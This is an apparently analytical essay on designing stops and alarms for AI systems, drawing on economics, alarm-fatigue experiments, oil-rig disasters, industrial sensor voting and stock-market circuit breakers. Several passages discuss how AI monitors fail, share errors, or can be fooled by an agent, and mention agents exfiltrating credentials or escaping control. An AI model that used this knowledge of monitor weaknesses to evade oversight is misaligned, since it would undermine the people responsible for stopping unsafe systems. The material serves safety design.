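Restarts are wasteful partly because they discard unfinished work. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many false alarms a simulated robot arm could tolerate if every alarm led to a reset. Even with an ideal detector that spotted each failure immediately, it could tolerate false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. A correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent failing, while a false alarm discards a good attempt and makes the robot start again. No real monitor had a lower cost than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons, though most looked acceptable on the usual detection measures.

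The worst outcome for these robots was running out of time, so the result doesn't apply to a system that might cause a catastrophe. The result also depends on the reset, since a robot that could continue from the same position after a check would lose only the time spent waiting.

### Paying to keep a choice open

After the alarm, an operator who can't investigate does best to carry on, at an expected cost of $98 million. Investigating first reduces that to about $65 million, not counting the $2 million for the pause. The pause is therefore worth up to about $33 million, only because it lets the operator get better information before deciding.

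Economists call this option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Because building is irreversible, a planner who expects to learn more should build now only if the average benefits exceed the average costs by some margin. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to firms' investments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared the simplest versions of the two approaches and found that both calculate option value as the average result of choosing after the facts are known minus the best average result of choosing now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished them more carefully,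 showing that one measures the value of learning if the choice is still open and the other measures the net value of keeping it open.

Under Fisher's condition, waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, so a pause has no option value if nobody investigates during it.

Operators should not always prefer the reversible stop, because harm can be irreversible too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows that there is reason to wait when the cost of acting can't be recovered, but reason to act early when the damage can't be repaired.

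Pindyck considers a $2 billion policy to end a form of pollution. Its expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour adopting it now. But waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because people will then know whether the pollution does $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year, and at $10 the policy isn't worth its cost. If society could recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy after ten years, and nothing else changed, adopting it now would be better by $98 million. Adopting it now becomes the better choice once about 75% of the cost is recoverable.

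The best economic argument for making stops easy to undo is that people should act on weaker evidence when they can get most of their money back. The $2 billion withdrawal would be a reasonable response to many more alarms if the operator could reverse it in a day.

Pindyck also considers a case where the policy's cost is still unrecoverable but the pollution disperses half as fast. Acting immediately is then worth $162 million more than waiting. A dangerous model whose weights have leaked is an extreme case of such lasting harm.

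Whether the irreversible cost of acting outweighs the irreversibility of the damage depends on the problem. Sims reports that in environmental policy it often does, which favours waiting, but reconsiders that result for damage with a tipping point. An AI that escapes human control looks much more like a tipping point than like slowly accumulating pollution, so I would not rely on the usual environmental result here.

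### The pressure to switch a stop off

A stop can satisfy the trigger rule and still be switched off, because somebody has to keep it enabled between emergencies. Suppose our operator has two false triggers a year and one real event a century. The protection is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $80 million a year.

False triggers cost $4 million a year if each one causes a pause, which is far less than the protection is worth. If each one causes a withdrawal, they cost $4 billion a year, fifty times what the protection is worth. An operator would then be right to disable automatic withdrawal, even if it were acting on behalf of the public. Automatic withdrawal would be worthwhile only with fewer than one false trigger every 25 years.

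The operator may disable the pause, however, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. An operator who bears 4% of the harm gains only $3.2 million a year from the protection but pays the full $4 million for false triggers. Dropping the pause saves the operator $0.8 million a year and leaves society $76 million a year worse off. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds a similar bias in land development, where private developers invest more than is best for society when they control the decision.

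A small change would be enough for the operator to keep this pause. The operator would break even if it bore 5% of the harm, perhaps through stricter liability, or if each pause cost $1.6 million. A fallback that did 80% of the system's work would reduce the annual cost of false triggers from $4 million to $0.8 million. No comparable change would be enough for the operator to keep the withdrawal.

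Even an operator who bore all the harm might lose patience. Over ten years, a manager would expect about 20 false triggers and have a 90% chance of never seeing a real event. From that manager's experience alone, the mechanism would look useless. Lecture notes from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* warn that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a security system. Experiments have measured how people react to false alarms.

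One possible response is to trigger less often. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that heeds fewer warnings as more of them prove false. When acting costs 1% of the potential loss, the simple rule is to warn once the probability reaches 1%. If the public is moderately intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold in their model can be about 30%, and moving to it cuts expected costs by more than half when confident forecasts are common. When such forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people then ignore nearly every warning the forecaster can give.

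Dangerous AI incidents are probably closer to the second case, so I doubt operators can solve the problem just by waiting for more certainty. Less disruptive stops look more promising. In Roulston and Smith's model, people's patience depends only on how often warnings are false, but a worker may forgive ten half-hour pauses more easily than one lost month. Nobody knows exactly how false alarms affect patience, and Roulston and Smith call the relationship "poorly understood" even for weather warnings.

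### The case for stops that are hard to undo

The calculations so far mostly favour pauses, assuming the person applying the rule will do so honestly when a profitable system is at stake. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption.

Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes how limiting a policymaker's discretion can improve outcomes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, persuaded economists of this. A central bank may sincerely promise low inflation, then find a little extra inflation attractive once employers and workers have agreed wages. Employers and workers expect this, so inflation ends up higher with no lasting benefit. Economists had previously seen little point in limiting discretion because, as Stanley Fischer explained in 1988, a policymaker with full discretion could always choose whatever a good rule would have required. Thomas Schelling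 had made a related point about conflict, where a party can gain by visibly giving up the option to retreat.

A developer that has paused its best model faces similar pressure to restart it. Each week of the pause costs revenue and lets rivals catch up, and the people judging whether the danger has passed may work for the company. Anthropic, for example, dropped its own pause commitment, citing rivals that had not made matching promises. A developer that has destroyed the weights can't restart the model, however strong the pressure.

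But a stop works as a commitment because the person under pressure can't lift it alone, which doesn't require the stop to be expensive. An outside body could hold the authority to restart a system that could otherwise resume in a minute. Supporters of costly stops can fairly answer that a company may lobby that body for a restart, which would be pointless if the weights had been destroyed. This is a real advantage of destruction, but only after somebody has triggered it. Before then, the prospect of losing the weights gives the company more reason to decide that the evidence is too weak. An automatic trigger would remove that temptation, but false triggers would then cost our operator $4 billion a year, giving it a strong reason to disable the mechanism.

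Commitments can also turn out to be impossible to keep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay to AI development. Without protection, the final model's monthly risk would be 57 times the limit. In the paper's central case, safety researchers would need at least 17.2 months to reduce it enough, even with all the laboratory's computing power, and development may last at most 30 months. The regulator has to commit before knowing how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as the central case assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

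Another argument for costly stops is deterrence. Suppose a safety measure would cut the annual chance of a real event from 1% to 0.5%. If the event would trigger a $2 billion withdrawal, the measure saves the developer $10 million a year in expected stopping costs. If it would trigger only a $2 million pause, the measure saves $10,000. The threat of withdrawal therefore gives the developer a much stronger reason to build a safe system.

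Withdrawing a system after every trigger gives the developer a stronger reason to avoid alarms than a cheap pause does. With two false triggers a year and one real event a century, false triggers account for more than 99% of the expected cost of withdrawals. The developer's cheapest way to reduce that cost may be to make the detector less sensitive. It would be better to keep the pause cheap and impose a large fine if an investigation confirms that the developer was at fault. But fines may arrive years later or exceed what the company can pay. In those cases, an immediate withdrawal could deter more, provided that someone outside the company controls the detector.

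A stronger argument is that harm can continue during a pause. Gan distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a more capable model, from "state hazard", the danger of having the current model in use. Pausing development removes only the step hazard.

The two-stage rule changes substantially if the harm continues while our operator investigates. Suppose that withdrawing the system afterwards prevents only 40% of the loss instead of 80%. Pausing to investigate is then worthwhile when the chance of danger is between about 1.2% and 32%, rather than between 0.4% and 77%. At a 50% chance of danger, the operator should now withdraw the system immediately. At the 0.98% chance estimated after the alarm, even a pause is no longer worthwhile.

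Often the operator could solve this with a broader pause that is just as reversible, for example by cutting off all users as well as halting development. The argument for irreversible action is sound when nothing reversible will work in time, as may happen during a theft of the weights.

Making a system safe may also take much longer than any cheap pause allows. In one of Gan's policies, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research. It later resumes development at the original pace, using part of a much larger computing supply, and keeps the rest on safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all service for the first two years, and 13% of its value over five years. The calculation uses guesses from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8% figure depends on a minimum productivity for safety research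 that nobody has measured. Still, if the risk at full speed is anywhere near 75%, a stop lasting many months would be justified.

Cheap pauses also tend to end by default. The timer runs out or the shift changes, and the system resumes though nobody has found the fault. Such a pause may only postpone the harm, in which case s is close to zero and the pause isn't worth triggering, however cheap it is. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), on companies adopting AI, counts a sequence of decisions as a real option only if a meaningful decision is still to come. A pause that ends automatically fails this test because nobody has to decide whether to resume.

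Tying the restart to a finding instead of a timer avoids this, but it makes false triggers more expensive, because harmless systems also wait for the finding. If a pause costs $2 million a day and there are two false triggers a year, each could last 20 days before the total cost reached the $80 million that the protection is worth to the public. Our operator would object to even one day because it bears only 4% of the harm, so someone else has to set the default.

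## False alarms and disabled safety systems: experiments and accident investigations

An alarm that is right only 1% of the time can justify a $2 million pause, but somebody still has to respond to it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to stop responding after too many false alarms.

### Responding to alarms that are often false

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with alarms made up of coloured lights and cockpit sounds. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none.

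Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms leads to avoidable mistakes. If 75% of alarms are true and a student answers 75% of them at random, the student makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. Answering every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Matching is also dangerous when true alarms are rare. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms that were true only 1% of the time, but someone who matched that rate would ignore 99 of every 100 real dangers.

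Later work found more people who answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. Each group had a system whose alarms were correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and the experimenters told the students how reliable their system was. By the second block of 100 decisions, students with the two most reliable systems answered almost every alarm, while those with the least reliable system answered about 16%. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

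Those 16 behaved quite rationally. A correct decision about an alarm earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the error was missing a danger or responding to a false alarm. With those payoffs, answering an alarm was worthwhile only if it was more likely than not to be true. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the other task, which earned points too.

A company that monitors its AI systems may calculate that a pause is worthwhile even at a one-in-4,000 chance of harm, provided the pause would prevent the harm by itself. But if the engineer on call expects as much blame for a needless pause as for a missed danger, the engineer will pause only when harm seems at least 50% likely, and better training won't change that threshold.

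In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image showing whether a container was really faulty. They left far fewer alarms unanswered, even though each check kept them from their other task for about eight seconds. The improvement persisted when Manzey and colleagues made checking more laborious, but adding another task to the students' workload did affect it. An alarm is therefore more useful when it comes with the evidence behind it, provided that the person receiving it isn't too busy to look.

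*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. On average, people acted on 44% of alarms without checking. When the share of true alarms was ten percentage points higher, people acted without checking about seven points more often and checked about five points less often. The checking figures came from only three of the studies, so they are much less certain.

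Averages can hide what individuals do. In an experiment reported in Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students flew a simulated surveillance drone and looked for people in photographs, with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time. The average rate of acting on alarms without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter of the session to 54% in the last. But 31 of the 41 students had ended up at one extreme or the other, split almost evenly between those who nearly always acted without checking and those who hardly ever did, so the rising average did not reflect a group slowly learning to match the alarms' reliability. A laboratory that measured only its staff's average response to alarms could easily miss that half of them had stopped acting on them.

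### Are false alarms worse than misses?

A designer can usually reduce a detector's misses by making it more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006 report; journal version 2007) compared the two kinds of error directly. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials.

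One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

| Aid | Average time to respond to a failure | Students' sensitivity in telling failures from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
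| Perfect | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse than those with no aid. They still responded to 93% of its true alarms, so the harm came mostly from slower responses, probably because they checked the gauge each time. They also followed the target less accurately while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure and they had no reason to watch the gauge then. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. The two imperfect aids did not differ significantly on the joystick task, and each group had only eight students.

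Other work, however, supports accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested student pilots with a display of nearby air traffic and found that systems prone to misses were harmful enough to justify a higher rate of false alarms. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a reason to expect the same for trains, where a false alarm may only cause a delay but a person the system misses may die. It also cites an experiment in which obvious misses and obvious false alarms did similar harm to people's trust.

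I find it hard to draw a general rule from this. Each false alarm in Dixon's experiment took about a second of a student's attention, and that was enough to cancel the benefit of an aid that never missed anything. But the students could read the gauge themselves. Someone overseeing thousands of AI agents can't check every agent directly, so having no alarm would be far worse for them than it was for the students.

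### How reliable an aid needs to be

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration and estimated 65%, with a wide margin of error. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found a similar pattern. Aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's detection, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

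The 70% figure covers everything the aid does, including staying silent when nothing is wrong, so it can't be applied to rare dangers. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector that never sounds is 99.99% reliable even though it misses every danger. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65% mark if they counted every correct silence and failed if they counted none. They could not establish a minimum share of alerts that must be true, which is the figure an AI company would most want.

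### Alarms at work

Air traffic controllers seem to cope with false alarms better than students do. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts at five US facilities. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft.

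*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a system in West African airspace produced 315 conflict alerts over 11 months, and that reviewers classified 313 as false. In *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses in a children's hospital, where fewer than 1% of the bedside alarms called for action. The nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. The study doesn't prove that false alarms caused the delay, because nurses are busy and may have had good reason to think that a particular child was fine.

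AI monitoring is probably more like hospital monitoring than air traffic control. Air traffic controllers track the traffic themselves and use the alert as a backup, whereas staff who oversee AI agents often learn of a problem only through the monitor. If real dangers are rare, most of the monitor's alarms will be false.

Laboratory tasks are also limited because the students could ignore an alarm but couldn't turn it off, raise its threshold or persuade a manager to remove it. Disabling an alarm in these ways is the response that matters most for a last-resort control. The students worked for small payments and met dozens of real failures in an hour or two, whereas a plant manager might work for ten years without meeting one. The decision model predicts that such a manager will disable a costly safeguard, and accident investigations give some idea of how this happens.

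### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing eleven people. Transocean owned the rig and BP was leasing it. The general alarm, which warns everyone to go to their emergency stations, could sound automatically when sensors detected fire or gas. Transocean had set it to "inhibited", which meant the sensors still sent readings to the bridge, but somebody there had to sound the alarm by hand.

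Michael Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told the official investigation that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice, and that the individual gas detectors were working. This defence is plausible, because a crew that gets up for nothing several nights a week will be tired and may be slow to get up for a real fire.

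But with that setting, the general alarm no longer sounded automatically. A few people on the bridge had to sound it, and that night they had too much to deal with. Many gas alarms lit up almost at once, and the officer at the panel sounded the general alarm only after the first explosion. An automatic alarm would have given the crew at most a couple of minutes' more warning. It may not have saved the men who died, since most of them were working on or near the drill floor.

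The engines probably mattered more. They kept running as gas spread towards their air intakes, and nobody on the bridge used the emergency shutdown for the engine rooms. US Coast Guard investigators concluded that using it might have prevented or delayed the explosions there. The shutdown was hard to order because the rig had no anchors and used its engines to stay above the well. Cutting them on a false alarm could have let the rig drift while still attached to the seabed.

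The last resort was the emergency disconnect, which is meant to seal the well and release the rig from it. A needless disconnect would have meant days of lost work, and BP was paying about half a million dollars a day for the rig alone. The subsea supervisor, Christopher Pleasant, testified that when he reached the bridge and said he was going to disconnect, the captain told him to calm down because they were not disconnecting. Pleasant pressed the button anyway, about seven minutes after the first explosion. The panel lights changed, but the rig stayed connected, probably because the explosions had already damaged the cables to the seabed.

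The Coast Guard found that command of the rig was divided. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain took over when it was under way or in an emergency. When the explosions began, authority did not pass clearly to the captain, who asked the manager's permission to disconnect. The investigators thought this confusion might have affected the decision about disconnecting. This arrangement would have caused little trouble on an ordinary day. A drill that started with an agreed emergency would not have revealed the problem, because the difficult part was deciding that the emergency had started.

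### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea run by Occidental, exploded on the evening of 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline to shore and kept producing after the first explosion. Claymore continued for about an hour, although its crew could see the fire. Pressure from the two platforms' oil helped push more oil out of Piper's broken pipework and into the flames.

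Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and reported in 1990, was more concerned with the failure of managers on the Claymore and Tartan platforms to decide than with the cost of a shutdown. Other accounts often blame that cost, since it could take days to restart production. Both managers had the authority to stop production. Claymore's manager was reluctant to use it and tried to contact the company's management onshore, while his pipeline pressure looked steady and the emergency was on another platform. Cullen concluded that the normal selection and training of such managers did not guarantee that they could make critical decisions under extreme stress.

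The two explanations overlap. If Claymore could have stopped for ten minutes and restarted without loss, its manager would have had little need to consult anyone. Clear authority matters less when stopping causes little loss, because people worry less about exceeding theirs.

However, an earlier stop might not have saved Piper. Large gas pipelines also ran to the platform, and the first ruptured about twenty minutes after the initial explosion. A pipeline that long takes hours to empty, so the gas already inside would have fed the fire whatever the other platforms had done by then.

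Piper also had a disabled safeguard. Its fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, in case a pump sucked a diver into its intake. The pumps were on manual that night, and the men who tried to reach the controls could not get through the fire. A 1983 Occidental audit had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes, which was already the practice on Claymore.

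The crew had a good reason to disable the pumps, because starting one could kill somebody, but it was a mistake to disable them for every dive. AI companies will face similar cases, such as when engineers suspend an automatic stop during a delicate database migration. They can limit the risk by suspending it only for the affected system and setting it to switch back on automatically when the work should be finished.

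### Using several sensors to reduce false trips

Chemical plants and refineries can't tolerate many false triggers either, since each one may halt production for days. Their engineers often install several sensors instead of disabling the safeguard, and use a voting rule to set how many must detect danger before the plant shuts down. A "one of two" rule requires detection by either of two sensors, while "two of three" requires detection by any two of three.

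Suppose each sensor falsely signals danger F times a year, and develops hidden faults, which would make it miss a real danger, D times a year. Technicians test the sensors every T years and take R years to repair one that has given a false signal. If all these numbers are small and the sensors fail independently, the standard approximations are:

| Arrangement | False trips per year | Average probability of failing when needed |
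|---|---|---|
| One of one | F | DT/2 |
| One of two | 2F | (DT)²/3 |
| Two of three | 6F²R | (DT)² |

With one sensor, a hidden fault goes unnoticed for half the test interval T on average, so the probability of missing a danger is DT/2, where D is the rate of hidden faults. Adding a second sensor makes a missed danger much less likely, because both must have failed, but it doubles the false trips. If two of three sensors must signal to cause a trip, a false trip requires two false signals. The first can come from any of the three sensors, at a rate of 3F, where F is the rate for each sensor. One of the other two must then give a false signal within the repair time R, which has a probability of about 2FR. The rate of false trips is therefore about 3F × 2FR, or 6F²R.

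This example uses a sensor that gives a false signal once every ten years (F = 0.1) and develops a hidden fault once every fifty years (D = 0.02). Technicians test it once a year (T = 1), and repairs take just under four days (R = 0.01). For the last two columns, 10% of the failures of each type are assumed to affect all the sensors at once.

| Arrangement | Time between false trips, independent | Failure when needed, independent | Time between false trips, 10% shared | Failure when needed, 10% shared |
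|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10 years | 1 in 100 | 10 years | 1 in 100 |
| One of two | 5 years | 1 in 7,500 | 5 years | 1 in 900 |
| Two of three | 1,667 years | 1 in 2,500 | 95 years | 1 in 750 |

If the sensors are independent, two-of-three voting nearly eliminates false trips and is 25 times less likely than a single sensor to fail when needed. Technicians can also repair one sensor while the other two protect the plant, which removes a common excuse for bypassing the whole system.

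Shared failures remove much of the benefit of using three sensors. The same technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or one frozen pipe may block them all. If 10% of failures are shared, false trips are about 17 times as frequent as the simple formula predicts. Three sensors are still much better than one, but adding a fourth or fifth of the same type would barely help, because nearly all the remaining false trips come from shared failures.

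The arithmetic is slightly different for AI monitors, because they misjudge particular cases rather than break down and wait for repair. The detector described earlier judges 99% of both dangerous and harmless cases correctly, but danger is so rare that fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. A $2 billion withdrawal is justified only if at least 25% are correct. If three such detectors made independent errors and an alarm required at least two of them to agree, they would raise a false alarm on only about 0.03% of harmless cases. About 25% of their joint alarms would be correct, just enough to justify the withdrawal.

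If all three detectors shared a tenth of their errors, only about 7% of the joint alarms would be correct. If they shared half, 2% would be correct, hardly better than with a single detector. Monitors built on similar models could easily share that many errors, because they are trained on much the same data and are likely to wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless behaviour. An agent that can fool one of them may also fool the others. Three copies of one model with different instructions should therefore count as close to one monitor.

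It would be better to combine monitors that look at different things, such as one that reads an agent's written reasoning, one that watches network traffic, and a decoy password. The number of monitors that must agree can also differ between a pause and a withdrawal. If either of two independent monitors could trigger a pause, about 0.5% of the alarms would be correct, and the pair would miss one danger in 10,000. When a real danger would still require a withdrawal afterwards, pausing to investigate is worthwhile if more than about 0.4% of alarms are correct, so these alarms would justify a pause. The operator could then require two of three monitors to agree before withdrawing the model.

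### Calling for help before stopping

Toyota's factories use a different method, which relies more on people than on sensors. A worker who notices a problem on the assembly line pulls the andon cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader while the line keeps moving. If the leader can fix the problem before the car reaches a marked point at the end of the workstation, a second pull cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise that section stops automatically, and a few spare cars between sections keep the rest of the factory running for a while.

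The first pull of the cord takes only a minute or two of a team leader's time, so managers can encourage workers to pull it whenever they are unsure. The worker doesn't have to judge whether the problem is serious enough to stop the line. But the line will stop unless somebody decides it needn't, so a slow or distracted leader can't let a defect through by doing nothing. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, work also continues during a check, but it stops only if staff pause it.

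This works because a badly fitted door does no further harm in the next minute. A worker whose sleeve is caught in a machine needs an immediate stop, and factories have separate emergency stops for that. An AI agent that has written some odd code in an isolated test may also be safe to leave running briefly, but an agent that is copying credentials to an outside server is much closer to the emergency case.

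Railways have changed how passenger alarms stop trains. Pulling the traditional alarm in a carriage applied the brakes directly, wherever the train was. That is a good response if someone is hanging from a door, but if there is a fire on board, it may stop the train in a tunnel or on a bridge, where passengers can't easily get out and firefighters can't easily get in. False alarms caused delays and could also injure people. Perez points out that even stopping an escalator without cause can injure riders.

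On many modern trains, the alarm instead alerts the driver, who can often talk to the passenger over an intercom and take the train to the next station before stopping. The passenger can still raise the alarm without anyone's permission, but the driver chooses where to stop. Under European Union rules, the brakes come on automatically unless the driver acknowledges the alarm within about ten seconds. While the train is standing at a platform or just leaving one, the alarm still applies the brakes immediately, because somebody may be trapped in a door and the train is already in a good place to stop.

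## Trading halts: the longest record of automatic pauses

Stock exchanges pause trading according to preset rules, so nobody has to decide at the time whether an alarm justifies a stop. American exchanges adopted market-wide pauses, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading shares, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Exchanges now pause individual stocks thousands of times a year and keep precise records of the trades before and after each pause, so researchers can study these pauses in far more detail than most other stops.

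### How the American safeguards fit together

The broadest safeguard depends on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Under rules approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. After a fall of 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, presumably because too little time would remain to reopen properly before the market closes at 4 p.m.

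The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the price bands for individual stocks. Exchanges block trades too far from a stock's average price over the last five minutes, usually more than 5% away for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. A large company's stock averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75 and nobody accepts or cancels it within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

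In 2025 stocks and funds reached the edge of a band in this way 97,195 times, but only 11% of these episodes became pauses. The rest cleared up within the 15 seconds. This is a small version of the two-stage rule, in which an operator checks before taking a more disruptive step. There were 10,763 pauses across roughly 10,800 securities, so the average security lost about five minutes of trading in the year. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, although pauses had risen by 22.5% since 2024. The committee doesn't classify pauses as justified or false, so we can't calculate a false trigger rate even from this unusually good record.

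Other safeguards apply to trading firms. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block certain orders before they reach it. These include orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates. If these checks fail, an exchange's kill switch can cancel all of a firm's open orders and refuse new ones. Some exchanges do this automatically when the firm's trading passes a limit the firm set in advance.

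| Safeguard | Trigger | What stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | All US share trading | Auctions after 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 down 20% | All US share trading | Next trading day |
| Single-stock pause | Price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | One stock | Auction after at least five minutes |
| Exchange kill switch | A request or an exposure limit | One firm's orders on that exchange | The firm regains access |
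| Broker's risk checks | An oversized, mistaken or unaffordable order | That order | The broker corrects it |

The market-wide thresholds are well above the losses of an ordinary bad day. On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.36%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (2026). Later that month the index lost 8.6% in a week, according to Ro's *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal* (2026). But exchanges measure each day's fall from the previous close, so losses over several days don't add up toward a halt.

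The main recent change concerns overnight trading, which US exchanges planned to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows 20% price bands with no automatic pauses. If a stock closes at $100 and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. is at $104, it can trade overnight between $80 and $124.80. An exchange may still halt a stock, but the stock then stays halted until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m.

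The long halt makes sense because few people trade at night. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). A stock that reopened at 2 a.m. might find few buyers, so the rule delays the restart until there are likely to be more.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures in 20 minutes (Fortune, *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, jointly investigated and found that the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and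 made the program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the main futures contract for five seconds, because the waiting orders would have pushed its price down too far. Selling pressure eased and some buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. It might have recovered without the pause, but the immediate problem was a shortage of buyers, which a few seconds' wait can relieve.

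The pause didn't cover the shares themselves. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their programs when prices moved unusually fast so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

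The market-wide breaker didn't trigger. The Dow fell 9.2%, and the first threshold was then 10%, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020). Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

The breaker had been used only once before, on 27 October 1997. Exchanges had set the threshold at a fall of 350 points, which was only about 4.5% by then because share prices had risen so much. Prices fell quickly after the first halt, and another halt closed the market early. The next day the Dow recovered more than half its loss, which made the halts look unnecessary, so exchanges raised the threshold. After the breaker failed to trigger in the 2010 crash, they lowered the first threshold to 7% and began using the broader S&P 500.

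### Knight Capital's 45 minutes without a stop

A safeguard that monitors prices can miss a firm that is ruining itself. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker, began using new software that a technician had installed on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old program, and a setting meant for the new software switched it back on. The old program kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had been filled.

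According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff didn't usually read them.

Knight had no plan for responding to such a failure, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too and made the losses worse.

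Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so almost any pause would have been worth its cost. Most of the affected stocks didn't move far or fast enough to trigger their own pauses. A limit on Knight's total exposure, checked before each order left, would probably have stopped the faulty server early on. Rule 15c3-5 already required such controls, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. Several exchanges later introduced kill switches.

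### Troubled reopenings in August 2015

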